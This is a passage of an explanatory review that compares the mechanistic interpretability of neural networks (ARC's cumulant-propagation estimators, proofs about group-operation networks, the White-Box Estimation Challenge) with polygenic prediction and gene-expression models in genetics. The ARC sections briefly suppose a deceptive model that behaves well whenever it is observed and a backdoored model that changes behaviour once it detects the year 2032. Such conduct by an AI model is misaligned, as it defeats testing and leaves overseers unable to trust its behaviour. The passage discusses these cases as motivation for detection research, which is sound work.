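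Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same task and found a different algorithm. In their networks, neurons sorted rearrangements into sets called cosets. One coset, for example, contains every rearrangement that moves the third object to first place. The network could combine many such partial facts to compute the answer without multiplying matrices.

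Both teams had examined the weights and tested their accounts by intervening on the network. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found structure that both had missed. Each set of neurons works with a small collection of vectors, and the matrices for the group only rearrange these vectors. All the rearrangements that send a given vector to the same place form a coset. The matrix and coset accounts therefore each described part of the same mechanism, and evidence for either could look like evidence for a complete explanation.

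### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues tested their explanation more strictly than the earlier teams did, by turning it into a mathematical proof about the network's accuracy. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) had introduced this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, where they trained transformers with one layer and one attention head to output the largest of a few numbers.

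Four numbers from 0 to 63 give 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works. A shorter proof has to use the mechanism, in which the attention head attends most to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to. From the weights, a computer can calculate the most attention that could go to smaller numbers and how much that could change the output. If the correct answer would still get the highest score, the proof covers a whole family of inputs at once. Any input the proof can't cover counts as an error, so the true accuracy is at least the proven figure.

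Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies of this kind and tested them on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and explanations that matched the network more faithfully gave tighter bounds. But the shortest proofs lost a good deal of accuracy, because the weights contained many small departures from the simple explanation in which nobody could find a pattern.

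A proof has to assume that all these departures push towards the wrong answer. If there are 10,000 of them, each of size e, the worst possible total is 10,000e, whereas independent errors with random signs would typically add up to about 100e. The errors can also grow with each further layer. This is a serious obstacle to proofs about large networks, where the unexplained part is enormous.

For the group task, the proofs of Wu, Jaburi and colleagues ran three times faster than checking every pair and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. Proofs based only on the earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee. This difference is unusually good evidence that one explanation of a network is more complete than another. However, the speedup is modest, and the guarantee covers a list of inputs that a laptop could check in full.

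### ARC's matching sampling principle

ARC gives up the guarantee. Its estimators treat the unexplained parts of a network as random, with errors that mostly cancel, unless an explanation gives a reason to think otherwise. In the alarm example, where the probability is 10⁻¹⁸, this can avoid a great deal of sampling, but a hidden connection can make the estimate badly wrong.

ARC conjectures that every type of network has a mechanistic estimator that can match sampling in about the same time, given a suitable explanation no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's size. It calls this the matching sampling principle. ARC has no precise definition of "mechanistic", but it has a fairly clear idea of what the word excludes.

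Suppose a network takes n bits of input, a first analysis suggests that its average output is 0, and someone then runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would put it at 100/2ⁿ, counting the 100 tested inputs as 1 and keeping the estimate of 0 for the rest. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts this counterintuitive result because it thinks that a network that always outputs 1 must have a structure that explains why, and that the estimate for untested inputs should stay the same until that explanation is found. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* connects this caution with deception, since sampling would miss deception in a model that behaves well whenever it is observed.

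ARC believes the principle because it thinks a surprising average must have a cause. For example, a circuit with 100 input bits might output 1 on 49% of inputs when a simple analysis predicts 50%. Around 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If the difference arises because several parts of the circuit use the same inputs, an explanation can include that fact. If it arises because only the first 10 bits matter and the circuit happens to output 1 on fewer than half of their 1,024 combinations, an explanation can identify those bits, and the estimator can check every combination. In both cases, the estimator does at least as well as sampling.

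The principle as stated so far has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC closes it by testing the estimator on a randomly chosen question about the network, so that a short explanation can't contain all the answers in advance. Another version requires that finding the explanation take no more than a fixed multiple of the training time. This version matters more in practice, because a safety team can't use an explanation that nobody can find.

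### Cumulant propagation, layer by layer

The simplest mechanistic estimate tracks only the average of each component. It fails even on a tiny circuit such as (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), where each input is independently true half the time. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so multiplying these averages gives 1/16. The true probability is 1/8, because both brackets depend on x₂. A better method has to track how components vary together.

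In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues on ARC's team (2026) do this for an MLP in which every layer has n neurons. (Wilson Wu also worked on the group task.) Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A final matrix produces the outputs. The weights are random, with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and each entry of the input is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. They aim to find the average of each output over all possible inputs, for one particular set of weights.

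The method doesn't run a single input through the network. Instead, it calculates how the activity at each layer is distributed and describes the distribution by its cumulants. First-order cumulants are the means of the neurons, and second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants describe skew and relationships among three neurons, and so on. In a normal distribution all cumulants from the third order up are zero, so they measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. For a network of width 256, the calculation goes like this:

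1. **Input.** Every mean is 0, every variance is 1, and all other cumulants are 0.
2. **First matrix.** Each neuron's value is a weighted sum of normal variables, so it is normal too, with a variance of about 2. Two neurons draw on the same inputs and therefore have a slight correlation, typically around 1/√256 = 1/16. This step is exact.
3. **First ReLU.** Cutting off the negative half of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ leaves a mean of σ/√(2π), which is about 0.56 here. For the covariances, the algorithm writes ReLU as a sum of polynomials. The covariance after ReLU is then a series in powers of the covariance before it, and since the powers of 1/16 shrink quickly (1/256, then 1/4,096), a few terms are enough.
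4. **Second matrix.** The values are no longer normal, because none is negative. The matrix adds up 256 of them at a time, which brings the result close to a normal distribution again, and the higher-order cumulants record the remaining difference.
5. **Later layers.** The algorithm repeats the last two steps until it reaches the outputs, and then reports their means.

The user chooses K, the highest order of cumulant that the algorithm tracks. A layer of 256 neurons has 65,536 second-order cumulants, about 17 million third-order ones and over 4 billion fourth-order ones, though many are duplicates. The algorithm's squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the network's width, n, increases.

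A wide random network does contain the vast number of weak interactions on which the critics based their argument from complexity. But the interactions that involve many neurons at once affect the average so little that the algorithm can ignore nearly all of them.

However, the powers of the covariance shrink only for two different neurons, because a neuron is perfectly correlated with itself. Wu and colleagues therefore had to use a different calculation for terms in which the same neuron appears more than once, and for odd K they also tracked one extra total. When they removed these two corrections, the error no longer shrank as the network got wider.

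### How well it works on random networks

For networks of fixed depth and width n, Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm reaches a squared error of ε² in time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling, so it is faster by a factor of about n at large widths. The proof requires ε² to be no larger than about 1/n² and applies to networks with polynomial activation functions rather than ReLU. The result is an average over random weights, so the algorithm could do worse on a particular network.

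In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of width 256, the algorithms beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the computation. To know the right answers, the team had to run each network on about 17 billion inputs. Sampling that spreads its inputs evenly instead of choosing them at random improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10.

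Measured in arithmetic operations, the algorithm's advantage over sampling shrinks with depth. The better versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers, and by between 10 and 100 with four. With eight, they began to lose to sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithms often have a longer running time than sampling, because the team made no serious effort to optimise them for real hardware.

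The results for rare events matter most for safety. Jacob Hilton, one of the team, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Random tests today would be unlikely to reveal the change, so he argues for looking inside models (Hilton 2025, *Low probability estimation*). To create a rare event, the team changed the last step of the random networks so that a neuron outputs 1 if its value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. They gave the algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs. Sampling on that scale is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than about one in 5,700. The algorithm had a typical error under 30% for events around one in 570,000, and beat the alternatives until events were nearly a hundred times rarer than that.

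This does predict, from the weights, a quantity that testing on the same budget can't measure. But the rare event was just an unusually large value in a random network that does nothing useful. A model that waits for 2032 would contain machinery for recognising the date, and a random network has nothing like it.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports methods for other random problems. They roughly match sampling at estimating how many solutions a random logic puzzle has and how often a random input satisfies many linear conditions at once. The method for random permanents (a permanent is like a determinant without the minus signs) remains further behind sampling.

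### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd invited outsiders to enter the White-Box Estimation Challenge. Entrants submit a program that receives the weights of a random network and estimates the average activity of its neurons within a fixed computing budget. Any method is allowed, including sampling. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that ARC's methods break down as networks get deeper, but that ARC strongly expects the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

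In the first main phase, however, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The organisers then made the networks wider and shallower to give methods like cumulant propagation a better chance.

| Networks | Width | Hidden layers | Layers ÷ width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main experiment of Wu and colleagues | 256 | 4 | 1/64 |
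| Warm-up round | 256 | 8 | 1/32 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 |

The last column may explain why Phase 1 was so hard for mechanistic methods. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, as a share of the output's variance, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. If we use third-order cumulants and ignore the constant, this bound is 1/512 for Phase 1 and about 1/262,000 for Phase 2. Both budgets allow roughly 65,000 runs of the network, so plain sampling has a squared error of about 1/65,000 of the variance. By this crude comparison, sampling should be much more accurate than mechanistic methods in Phase 1 but might be less accurate in Phase 2.

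The Phase 1 entry *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), for example, ran every network on the same carefully arranged set of inputs, which did not depend on the weights. On the public test networks, it scored 4.2 times better than a plain sampling reference. In Phase 2, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) took a weighted average of two estimates, with 75% of the weight on one from propagated covariances and 25% on one from sampling. This improved on the entry's baseline by about a quarter.

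Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026, with the winners due in mid-November. The clearest result so far comes from Phase 1. Entrants had every weight, a cash incentive and permission to use any AI model, but running the network was still the better basis for an estimate. This counts against the expectation that mechanistic methods would win, but it doesn't refute the principle, which is only that a good enough estimator exists.

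### Why trained networks are harder

ARC compares its programme to a proof by induction. The base case is a random network, because training begins with one, and each training step corresponds to an inductive step. Nobody has yet carried out the inductive step for a network of practical interest.

The main obstacle is that training can make a high-order interaction large because it is useful. For example, six neurons might together detect something that no smaller set of them does. A layer of 256 neurons has about 370 billion sets of six, so an algorithm can't track them all, and one that stops at third- or fourth-order interactions will miss this one. The Alignment Research Center hopes to give the estimator "advice" about which interactions to track, with a program updating the advice after each training step. It doesn't yet have a general way to write or find such advice.

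The method's estimates change smoothly with the weights, so a program can use them to train a network without sampling any inputs. Wu and colleagues used them to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the method is only guaranteed to be accurate for random weights. In 2025, ARC was also working on a network with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second set of weights had been trained. It had made substantial progress on this narrow case but had not fully solved it.

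A mechanistic estimate also has to rely on examples of real inputs, because no formula describes the questions people will ask a chatbot. Alignment Research Center researchers consider this acceptable because training has shaped the model, but not the outside world, to look good to people, though they have spent little time on the details.

Most cryptographers believe that it is possible to scramble any program so thoroughly that no feasible analysis of the code can reveal more than its inputs and outputs do. If someone scrambled a network's weights like this, having them would be no better than being able to run the network. Ordinary training doesn't aim to do this, but the possibility means that no method can work on finished weights in every case, even in principle. This is one reason ARC wants to watch the training process and record structure as it forms.

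In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned as executive director in 2026, describes ARC's programme as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding explanations for networks is not much harder than training them, and he gives this less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

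## From genomes to traits and disease

Geneticists have worked for about twenty years on the similar problem of predicting people's traits from their DNA. Watson (2021) points out in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Genomics* that experts generally can't predict a person's health by reading their genome. Critics of mechanistic interpretability have this sort of failure in mind when they compare networks with living things. But Watson makes an exception for advanced statistical models, which now predict height fairly well and most common diseases poorly.

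### How geneticists find variants and add them up

A human genome is about three billion letters long, and most studies focus on single letters that commonly differ between people. Everyone inherits one copy of the genome from each parent, so a person can carry zero, one or two copies of a given variant.

A genome-wide association study tests these variants one at a time. For height, researchers fit the line

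height = a + βx + error,

where x is the number of copies a person carries and β is the average difference in height per copy. If they tested a million variants at the usual threshold of 1 in 20, chance alone would produce about 50,000 false discoveries. They therefore accept an association only if chance would produce one as strong less than 5 times in 100 million, which is 1 in 20 divided by a million. They also correct for ancestry, because any variant that happens to be common in a tall population would otherwise seem to make people tall.

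People inherit DNA in long stretches, so neighbouring variants tend to occur together. A variant with no effect on height will still show an association with it if it usually accompanies one that has an effect. Many of the variants that studies report are probably markers of this kind rather than causes.

A polygenic score combines the variants into a single prediction. For person i, the score is

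Sᵢ = β₁xᵢ₁ + β₂xᵢ₂ + … + βₘxᵢₘ,

where m is the number of variants, xᵢⱼ is the number of copies of variant j that the person carries, and βⱼ is that variant's weight. Researchers adjust the weights so that they don't count neighbouring markers twice. Suppose that three variants have weights of 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1 cm, and that someone carries two copies of the first, one of the second and none of the third. Their score is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 cm. For a disease, the weights describe changes in the logarithm of the odds of falling ill.

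The formula has no terms for interactions, so each variant adds the same amount to the score whatever other variants the person carries. Critics believe a large network's outputs depend on interactions between its components. If traits similarly depended mainly on nonlinear interactions between genes, one might expect these scores to fail completely.

### Height, the best case

Height is easy to measure and strongly heritable, and geneticists have found more genetic associations with it than with any other human trait. In *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022) combined 281 studies with a total of 5.4 million people and found 12,111 variants independently associated with height. Among people of European ancestry outside those studies, a score calculated from these variants explained 40% of the variance in height, and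 one calculated from about 1.1 million variants explained 45%.

These percentages are squared correlations between the score and actual height. Suppose that men's heights in some population have a standard deviation of 7 cm. Someone who guesses the average for every man will typically be wrong by about that much. With a score that reaches 45%, the typical error falls to 7 × √(1 − 0.45), or about 5.2 cm. This is a real improvement, but a man predicted to be 178 cm tall still has about a 95% chance of being anywhere between 168 and 188 cm.

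Parents' average height also predicts a person's height, without any DNA data. Yengo and colleagues found that it explained about 44% of the variance, so the best genetic score, built from 5.4 million genomes, did only about as well as this simple baseline. Together, the two explained 55%. The score also explained about a third of the variance between siblings, which parents' heights can't do because siblings have the same parents.

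Larger studies of Europeans would probably explain little more of the variation in height. When the sample grew from 2.5 million to 4 million Europeans, the number of variants rose from 7,020 to 9,863, but the explained variance rose by less than 2.7 percentage points. Knowledge of the biology levelled off much earlier. Using a 2010 dataset of 130,000 people, geneticists found the same broad groups of related genes as they did with the dataset of over five million. So they could identify the main biological processes long before they could predict height well, and most of the later improvement in prediction came from measuring thousands of tiny effects.

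### Why the scores lose accuracy in other populations

About three quarters of the participants in the height study had mainly European ancestry, and the 12,111 variants explained only 10% to 20% of the variance in height among people of other ancestries. According to Watson, people of white European ancestry make up nearly 80% of the participants in association studies overall, but about 16% of the world's population.

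The biology of height doesn't seem to differ much between populations. Yengo and colleagues found associations in mostly the same regions of the genome, and the variants had similar effects. They think the scores lose accuracy mainly because populations differ in how common each variant is and in which nearby variants tend to be inherited with it. A marker that reliably accompanies a causal variant in Europeans may not do so in people of African ancestry. In that group, a score using only 453 variants from studies of people with African ancestry explained 8.5% of the variance in height, while a score using 9,863 variants from studies of over four million Europeans explained 5.9% in one test sample and 7.0% in another.

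The researchers had found roughly the right genomic regions, but their predictions relied on correlations that held in the population they had studied. Something similar may happen when a circuit that researchers trace in a neural network on one version of a task fails on another.

### Missing heritability

Heritability limits how well any genetic score can predict a trait. *Solving the missing heritability problem* (Young, 2019) explains how researchers estimate heritability from twins. Identical twins share all their DNA and non-identical twins share half on average, so if identical twins are more alike, genes are probably responsible. A common rule of thumb is to take the trait's correlation in identical twins, subtract its correlation in non-identical twins, and double the result. If heights correlate at 0.9 in identical twins and 0.5 in non-identical twins, the heritability is about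 0.8. This assumes that identical twins don't have more similar environments than non-identical twins do.

Twin studies put the heritability of height at about 80%, but the 180 genomic regions linked to height by 2010 explained only about 10% of the variation, as *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face* recounts. Geneticists called this gap "missing heritability". *Using Extended Genealogy to Estimate Components of Heritability* lists many proposed explanations, including common variants with effects too small to detect, rare variants that the tests of the time did not cover, interactions between genes, and inflated estimates of heritability.

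Researchers have since traced most of the missing heritability to common and rare DNA variants rather than more exotic causes. Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, analysed the whole genomes of 347,630 people of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. Some pairs of unrelated people share slightly more DNA than others, and the method measures how much more alike those pairs are in each trait, without having to identify which variants matter. Across 34 traits and diseases, sequenced variants accounted for about 88% of the heritability that the team estimated from relatives. Common variants contributed 68% and rare ones 20%.

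| Trait | Heritability from relatives | Heritability from whole genomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Height | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| White blood cell count | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| LDL cholesterol | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Telomere length | 0.38 | 0.13 |

For 15 traits, the team could measure both figures precisely and found no significant difference between them. The remaining gap could come from extremely rare variants, large rearrangements of DNA, the roughly 8% of the genome missing from the team's reference sequence, or interactions that inflate the estimates from relatives.

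Knowing how much of a trait's variation the genome accounts for is not enough to predict the trait. The individual associations that Wainschtein and colleagues found explained, on average, only 31% of the heritability from common variants and 11% of the heritability from rare ones. To build a genetic score that predicts a trait, researchers need to estimate each variant's weight, which takes far more data than estimating total heritability.

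These results are also weaker evidence about interactions than they seem. The 88% refers to the additive part of heritability, which is the part that a weighted sum of variants can capture. That part can be large even when the mechanism consists entirely of an interaction. Suppose that a trait equals 1 if a person has both of two independent variants and 0 otherwise, and that each variant is present in a fraction p of people. The best weighted sum then explains 2p/(1 + p) of the variance. If p is 0.9, this is 95%, although neither variant has any effect without the other. The sum is nearly right for people with one or both variants, but for the 1% who have neither, it predicts −0.81 instead of 0.

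So an additive score can work well across a population without describing the mechanism, and its worst errors can occur in rare combinations. Hendrycks and Hiscott say the same about short descriptions of networks. The success of additive scores is still evidence against the idea that a system with thousands of interacting parts can't be usefully predicted from those parts.

### The omnigenic model

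In *An Expanded View of Complex Traits* (2017), Evan Boyle, Yang Li and Jonathan Pritchard proposed the omnigenic model to explain why thousands of variants affect height. They distinguished core genes, which affect a trait directly, from peripheral genes, which affect it only by altering the activity of core genes. For height, the core genes might include those for building cartilage and bone. Genes in a cell regulate one another in a densely connected network, so Boyle, Li and Pritchard argued that almost any gene active in the relevant cells slightly influences the core genes. Peripheral genes are so numerous that together they could account for most of a trait's heritability.

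This resembles the critics' picture of a large neural network, with many weak connections and no short list of causes. If the model is right, geneticists can learn little about how a trait works from most of the associations they find. But if the weak influences are mostly additive, a computer can sum them to predict the trait without anyone understanding the paths by which they act.

The height data support part of the model. The 12,111 variants lie in 7,209 segments that cover about 21% of the genome, and common variants in those segments account for essentially all of the heritability that common variants explain in Europeans. This counts against a strong version of the model, in which nearly every region of the genome affects height. The associations also cluster near genes whose mutations cause skeletal growth disorders, including 25 close together near one such gene, *ACAN*. However,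 a fifth of the genome can still contain very many peripheral genes, so a milder version of the model could well be right.

### Why a useful average can be a poor diagnosis

Polygenic scores have done much worse at predicting which people will fall ill, which is what doctors want to know. Hingorani, Gratton and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of polygenic risk scores in screening, prediction, and risk stratification*, collected published results for 926 scores covering 310 diseases. For each score, they chose a threshold that would flag 5% of the people who stay healthy, and calculated what share of the people who later get the disease it would flag. The median was 11%, so a typical score would miss 89% of them.

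The scores of future patients overlap heavily with everyone else's. Both groups' scores follow bell curves, and in a typical case the averages are only 0.4 standard deviations apart. A threshold that flags 5% of healthy people is 1.645 standard deviations above their average but only 1.245 above the future patients' average, so it detects only about 11% of future patients. According to Hingorani (2025), in *Assessment of the value of polygenic risk scores*, a good screening test would detect about 80% of cases, which requires the averages to be 2.5 standard deviations apart.

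How much a positive result means also depends on how common the disease is. Suppose that 3% of people will fall ill and a clinic tests 10,000 people with a typical score:

- Of the 300 who will fall ill, the score flags 11%, or 33 people.
- Of the 9,700 who won't, it flags 5%, or 485 people.
- Of the 518 people it flags, 33 will fall ill, which is about 6%.

A positive result therefore doubles a person's risk, from 3% to about 6%, but 94% of the people with one will stay healthy.

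A score that detects 11% of cases can look more impressive when people with high and low scores are compared. The fifth of people with the highest scores have about three times the odds of disease of the fifth with the lowest. For coronary artery disease at age 50, Hingorani and colleagues calculated ten-year odds of 1 to 41 for the lowest fifth and 1 to 11 for the highest. An insurer or a health service could use these odds to plan for large groups. But even in the highest fifth, about eleven in twelve people would not develop the disease within ten years.

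More data has helped only slightly. A 2023 score for coronary artery disease drew on a study with more than 269,000 patients and included variants for ten risk factors, such as blood pressure. Hingorani calculated that it detects 14% of cases, compared with 11% for a 2018 score. Adding genetic scores to ordinary risk factors in one large British dataset raised detection of heart disease and stroke from 60% to 61% and lowered the share of false positives from 24% to 23%. If everyone above the threshold took statins, doctors would need to test nearly 6,000 people's DNA to prevent one additional heart attack or stroke.

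Some doctors are more hopeful. *Precision Medicine—Are We There Yet?*, a review of genetic testing in primary care, argues that many small effects can add up to a level of risk worth acting on, and describes trials of scores in breast and prostate cancer screening. Even a score that couldn't diagnose cancer could be useful in screening if it helped decide who should have a more accurate test. But the scores of people who get the disease and people who don't would still overlap, however doctors used them. Predictions about neural networks can likewise be accurate about how often something happens but wrong about a particular case.

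### Reading gene expression from DNA

Scores don't explain how variants act, and most of the relevant variants lie outside the parts of genes that specify proteins. Wainschtein and colleagues attributed about 83% of the heritability they measured to DNA outside those parts. Much of this DNA probably matters because it influences gene expression, so geneticists want a model that can predict from any stretch of DNA how active the nearby genes will be.

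One such model, Enformer, takes about 200,000 letters of DNA around the start of a gene as input and predicts the gene's activity in many types of cell. It learned from the reference genome, a single standard human sequence, by comparing thousands of its regions. In principle it should be able to assess a variant that nobody has seen before, which a polygenic score can't do.

In 2023, two teams tested whether these models could predict differences between people. In *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models*, Huang, Shuai and colleagues (2023) used the genomes of 421 people and measurements of their gene expression in one type of blood cell. They chose 3,259 genes with nearby variants known to affect expression, inserted each person's variants into the reference sequence, and ran Enformer and three other models on the resulting sequences.

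The models predicted reasonably well which of a person's genes were more active than others. For Enformer, the average correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.55. Huang and colleagues then tested whether the models could predict, for one gene at a time, which people had higher activity. The correlations for all four models were centred close to zero, and for many genes the models predicted high activity in people who had low activity.

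Sasse, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression from DNA*, found much the same in brain tissue from 839 people. Across 6,825 genes, the average correlation between Enformer's predictions and the actual differences in expression between people was 0.01. Its predictions correlated significantly with actual expression for 598 genes, but for 195 of these the correlation was negative. Enformer did very well on a few genes. For *DDX11*, the correlation was 0.85, and the model had based its predictions on the single variant that a separate statistical analysis had identified as the cause.

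A much simpler method, PrediXcan, could find some of the information, so it was present in the DNA. PrediXcan fits a separate weighted sum for each gene, using data on how expression differs between people. Across the 1,570 genes for which Sasse and colleagues could compare the two methods, PrediXcan's average correlation was 0.26 and Enformer's was 0.02. However, PrediXcan can't assess a variant that is missing from its training data.

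Both studies show how much a single measure of accuracy can hide. A model can predict many of the large differences between genes by recognising general patterns in DNA. But differences between people often depend on one letter, and a model that has seen only one version of each region has had little opportunity to learn what changing a letter does. Zhang, Tasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Disease relevance and replicability of deep learning gene expression prediction*, found that the high scores of such models come largely from predicting whether a gene is on or off.

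### What AlphaGenome changed

Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome takes a million letters of DNA as input and predicts thousands of measurements, including gene expression and how cells cut and join RNA. Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* that the model matched or beat the best other models in 25 of 26 tests of predicting the effects of genetic variants. For example, it predicted that certain small insertions in leukaemia patients would increase the activity of *TAL1*, a cancer gene 7,500 letters away.

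Across 17,675 variants that probably affect gene expression, the correlation between AlphaGenome's predictions and the measured effects was 0.50. When Avsec and colleagues compared only the sizes of the effects, it fell to 0.10. AlphaGenome has therefore made progress on predicting the direction of an effect, the most glaring failure of earlier models, but it is still poor at predicting the size.

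AlphaGenome has also improved predictions for individual people, though less decisively. *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations* finds, using data from 953 people, that AlphaGenome does significantly better than Enformer across 300 genes.

An obvious remedy is to train models on many people's genomes, together with measurements of their gene expression. *Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal genomes* did this with Enformer and about 300 genes, using blood samples from 670 people. This improved the model's predictions of differences between people it hadn't seen, but only for genes in its training data. *Assessing large-scale genomic language models in predicting personal gene expression* reports the same pattern for other large models, including ones similar to AlphaGenome.

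This pattern suggests that the models mostly learn which variants matter near each gene, as PrediXcan does, rather than general rules they could apply elsewhere. *A scalable approach to investigating sequence-to-function predictions from personal genomes* reaches the same conclusion about its own models. In contrast, He, Palamuttam and Danko (2025), in *Training deep learning models on personalized genomic sequences improves variant effect prediction*, found that what models learned about variants from such training carried over to new cell types. But Zhang and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that predicting expression from personal genomes was still "far from solved" for studying disease.

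### Where knowing one gene is enough

Geneticists predict disease much better when a single gene has a large effect. People who inherit two copies of the sickle-cell variant, a change of one letter in a gene for haemoglobin, will have sickle-cell disease. Familial hypercholesterolaemia, which usually results from a mutation in one gene, raises the risk of coronary artery disease 15-fold up to age 50, according to Hingorani. The 5% of people who rank highest on the 2023 polygenic score have only about three times the risk of everyone else.

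Sickle-cell disease also shows how knowing a mechanism can lead to a treatment. Before birth, people make a different form of haemoglobin, which the sickle-cell variant doesn't affect. Association studies in 2007 and 2008 linked variants in the gene *BCL11A* to how much of this fetal haemoglobin adults produce, and laboratory work showed that *BCL11A* helps to switch it off. This implied that disabling *BCL11A* in blood-forming cells would switch fetal haemoglobin back on and relieve the disease. *Exagamglogene Autotemcel for Severe Sickle Cell Disease* (Frangoul, Locatelli and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of a gene-editing treatment that does this. Twenty-nine patients went at least a year without a severe pain crisis, out of the 30 who had been followed for long enough to assess this.

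This is an impressive prediction from a component to the health of a whole person. But it concerned a deliberate change to one part, and researchers had checked each step in cells and animals before treating anyone. They did not have to predict everything else about the patients.

Genetic evidence helps drug developers more generally. In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (2024), Minikel, Painter and colleagues found that drug programmes were 2.6 times as likely to get from clinical trials to approval if their target had a genetic link to the disease. Only about one programme in ten succeeds overall, so most of those with genetic support still fail.

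Minikel and colleagues also found that the size of the genetic effect made little difference to a drug's chance of success. A common variant may alter a gene's activity by only a few per cent, whereas a drug can block the gene's product almost entirely. Statins, for example, lower cholesterol a great deal, although common variants near the gene for the enzyme they block have only small effects on it. A component can therefore be an excellent place to intervene even if it is nearly useless for predicting who will fall ill.

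### Which causes of failure a network shares

Some of the shortfall in genetics comes from too little data, and this part has shrunk as studies have grown. But geneticists can study only so many people. If a variant accounts for one in 10,000 copies of a stretch of DNA, a database of 450,000 people will contain only about 90 copies of it, which is too few to measure a small effect. Biological datasets also contain only what current methods can measure and what researchers have chosen to study, as Cai, Kleist and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI for Biologists*. AI researchers face neither limit, so they are short of data mainly when a behaviour is very rare or the inputs they care about don't exist yet.

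Much of the rest is due to the environment. If the genome accounts for 40% of the variation in the risk of type 2 diabetes, even a perfect genetic score would miss the other 60%, which depends on things like what people will eat over the next thirty years. A neural network's environment is its input. Researchers can control that input in an experiment, so networks have the same problem only after they are released.

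Identical twins who grow up in the same home often get different diseases, partly because of chance events in their cells. In a language model, chance enters mainly when a program picks the next token, and researchers can read the probabilities for that step or make the program always choose the most likely token. Chance is therefore a poor reason to expect networks to be as hard to predict as patients.

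Of these causes, interactions are the one that neural networks most clearly share, and they may well matter more in networks than in genomes. A polygenic score can mostly ignore interactions because it uses ordinary genetic differences between people, each of which usually has only a small effect on the body. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, often remove whole components, which can activate backup attention heads, and training can strengthen any useful interaction. The success of additive scores for height is therefore only limited evidence that adding up the effects of a network's components will predict its behaviour, particularly on unusual inputs.

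## From gene expression to cell responses and patient outcomes

Models that take DNA as input still can't reliably predict how active a gene will be in a particular person, but biologists can skip that step by measuring gene expression directly. They then use these measurements to try to predict how a cell will respond to a change or how a patient will fare. Predicting a cell's response to a gene knockout is the closest thing in biology to predicting how an ablation will affect a neural network.

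### What a virtual cell is for

Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA copies of each gene in each of thousands of cells. It produces a table with a row for every cell and a column for every gene (humans have roughly 20,000 that code for proteins). The counts are noisy and often zero for genes the cell was using. Sequencing also destroys the cell, so biologists can't measure the same cell before and after a change and have to compare groups of cells instead.

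In Perturb-seq experiments, biologists use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to change different genes in different cells, then sequence all the cells together. From the data, they can tell which gene they changed in each cell and how the cell's other genes responded. They can lower a gene's expression with CRISPR interference or raise it with CRISPR activation.

A virtual cell is a model that predicts the results of such perturbations. It takes the expression of untreated cells and the name of the gene to be changed, and outputs the expression expected after the change. A reliable one would save a lot of work, because 20,000 genes form about 200 million pairs, and a pair may behave differently in each type of cell. Some cells don't multiply outside the body, so biologists can hardly run these experiments on them.

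Many virtual cells are foundation models, which learn general patterns from tens of millions of cells before anyone adapts them to a task. They typically train by filling in hidden parts of each cell's data, and so learn which genes rise and fall together. As *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* explains, researchers can then set one gene to zero in the input and see what the model predicts for the others. These predictions can be wrong when two genes rise and fall together because a third controls both, since knocking out one then won't affect the other.

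### Large models against simple sums

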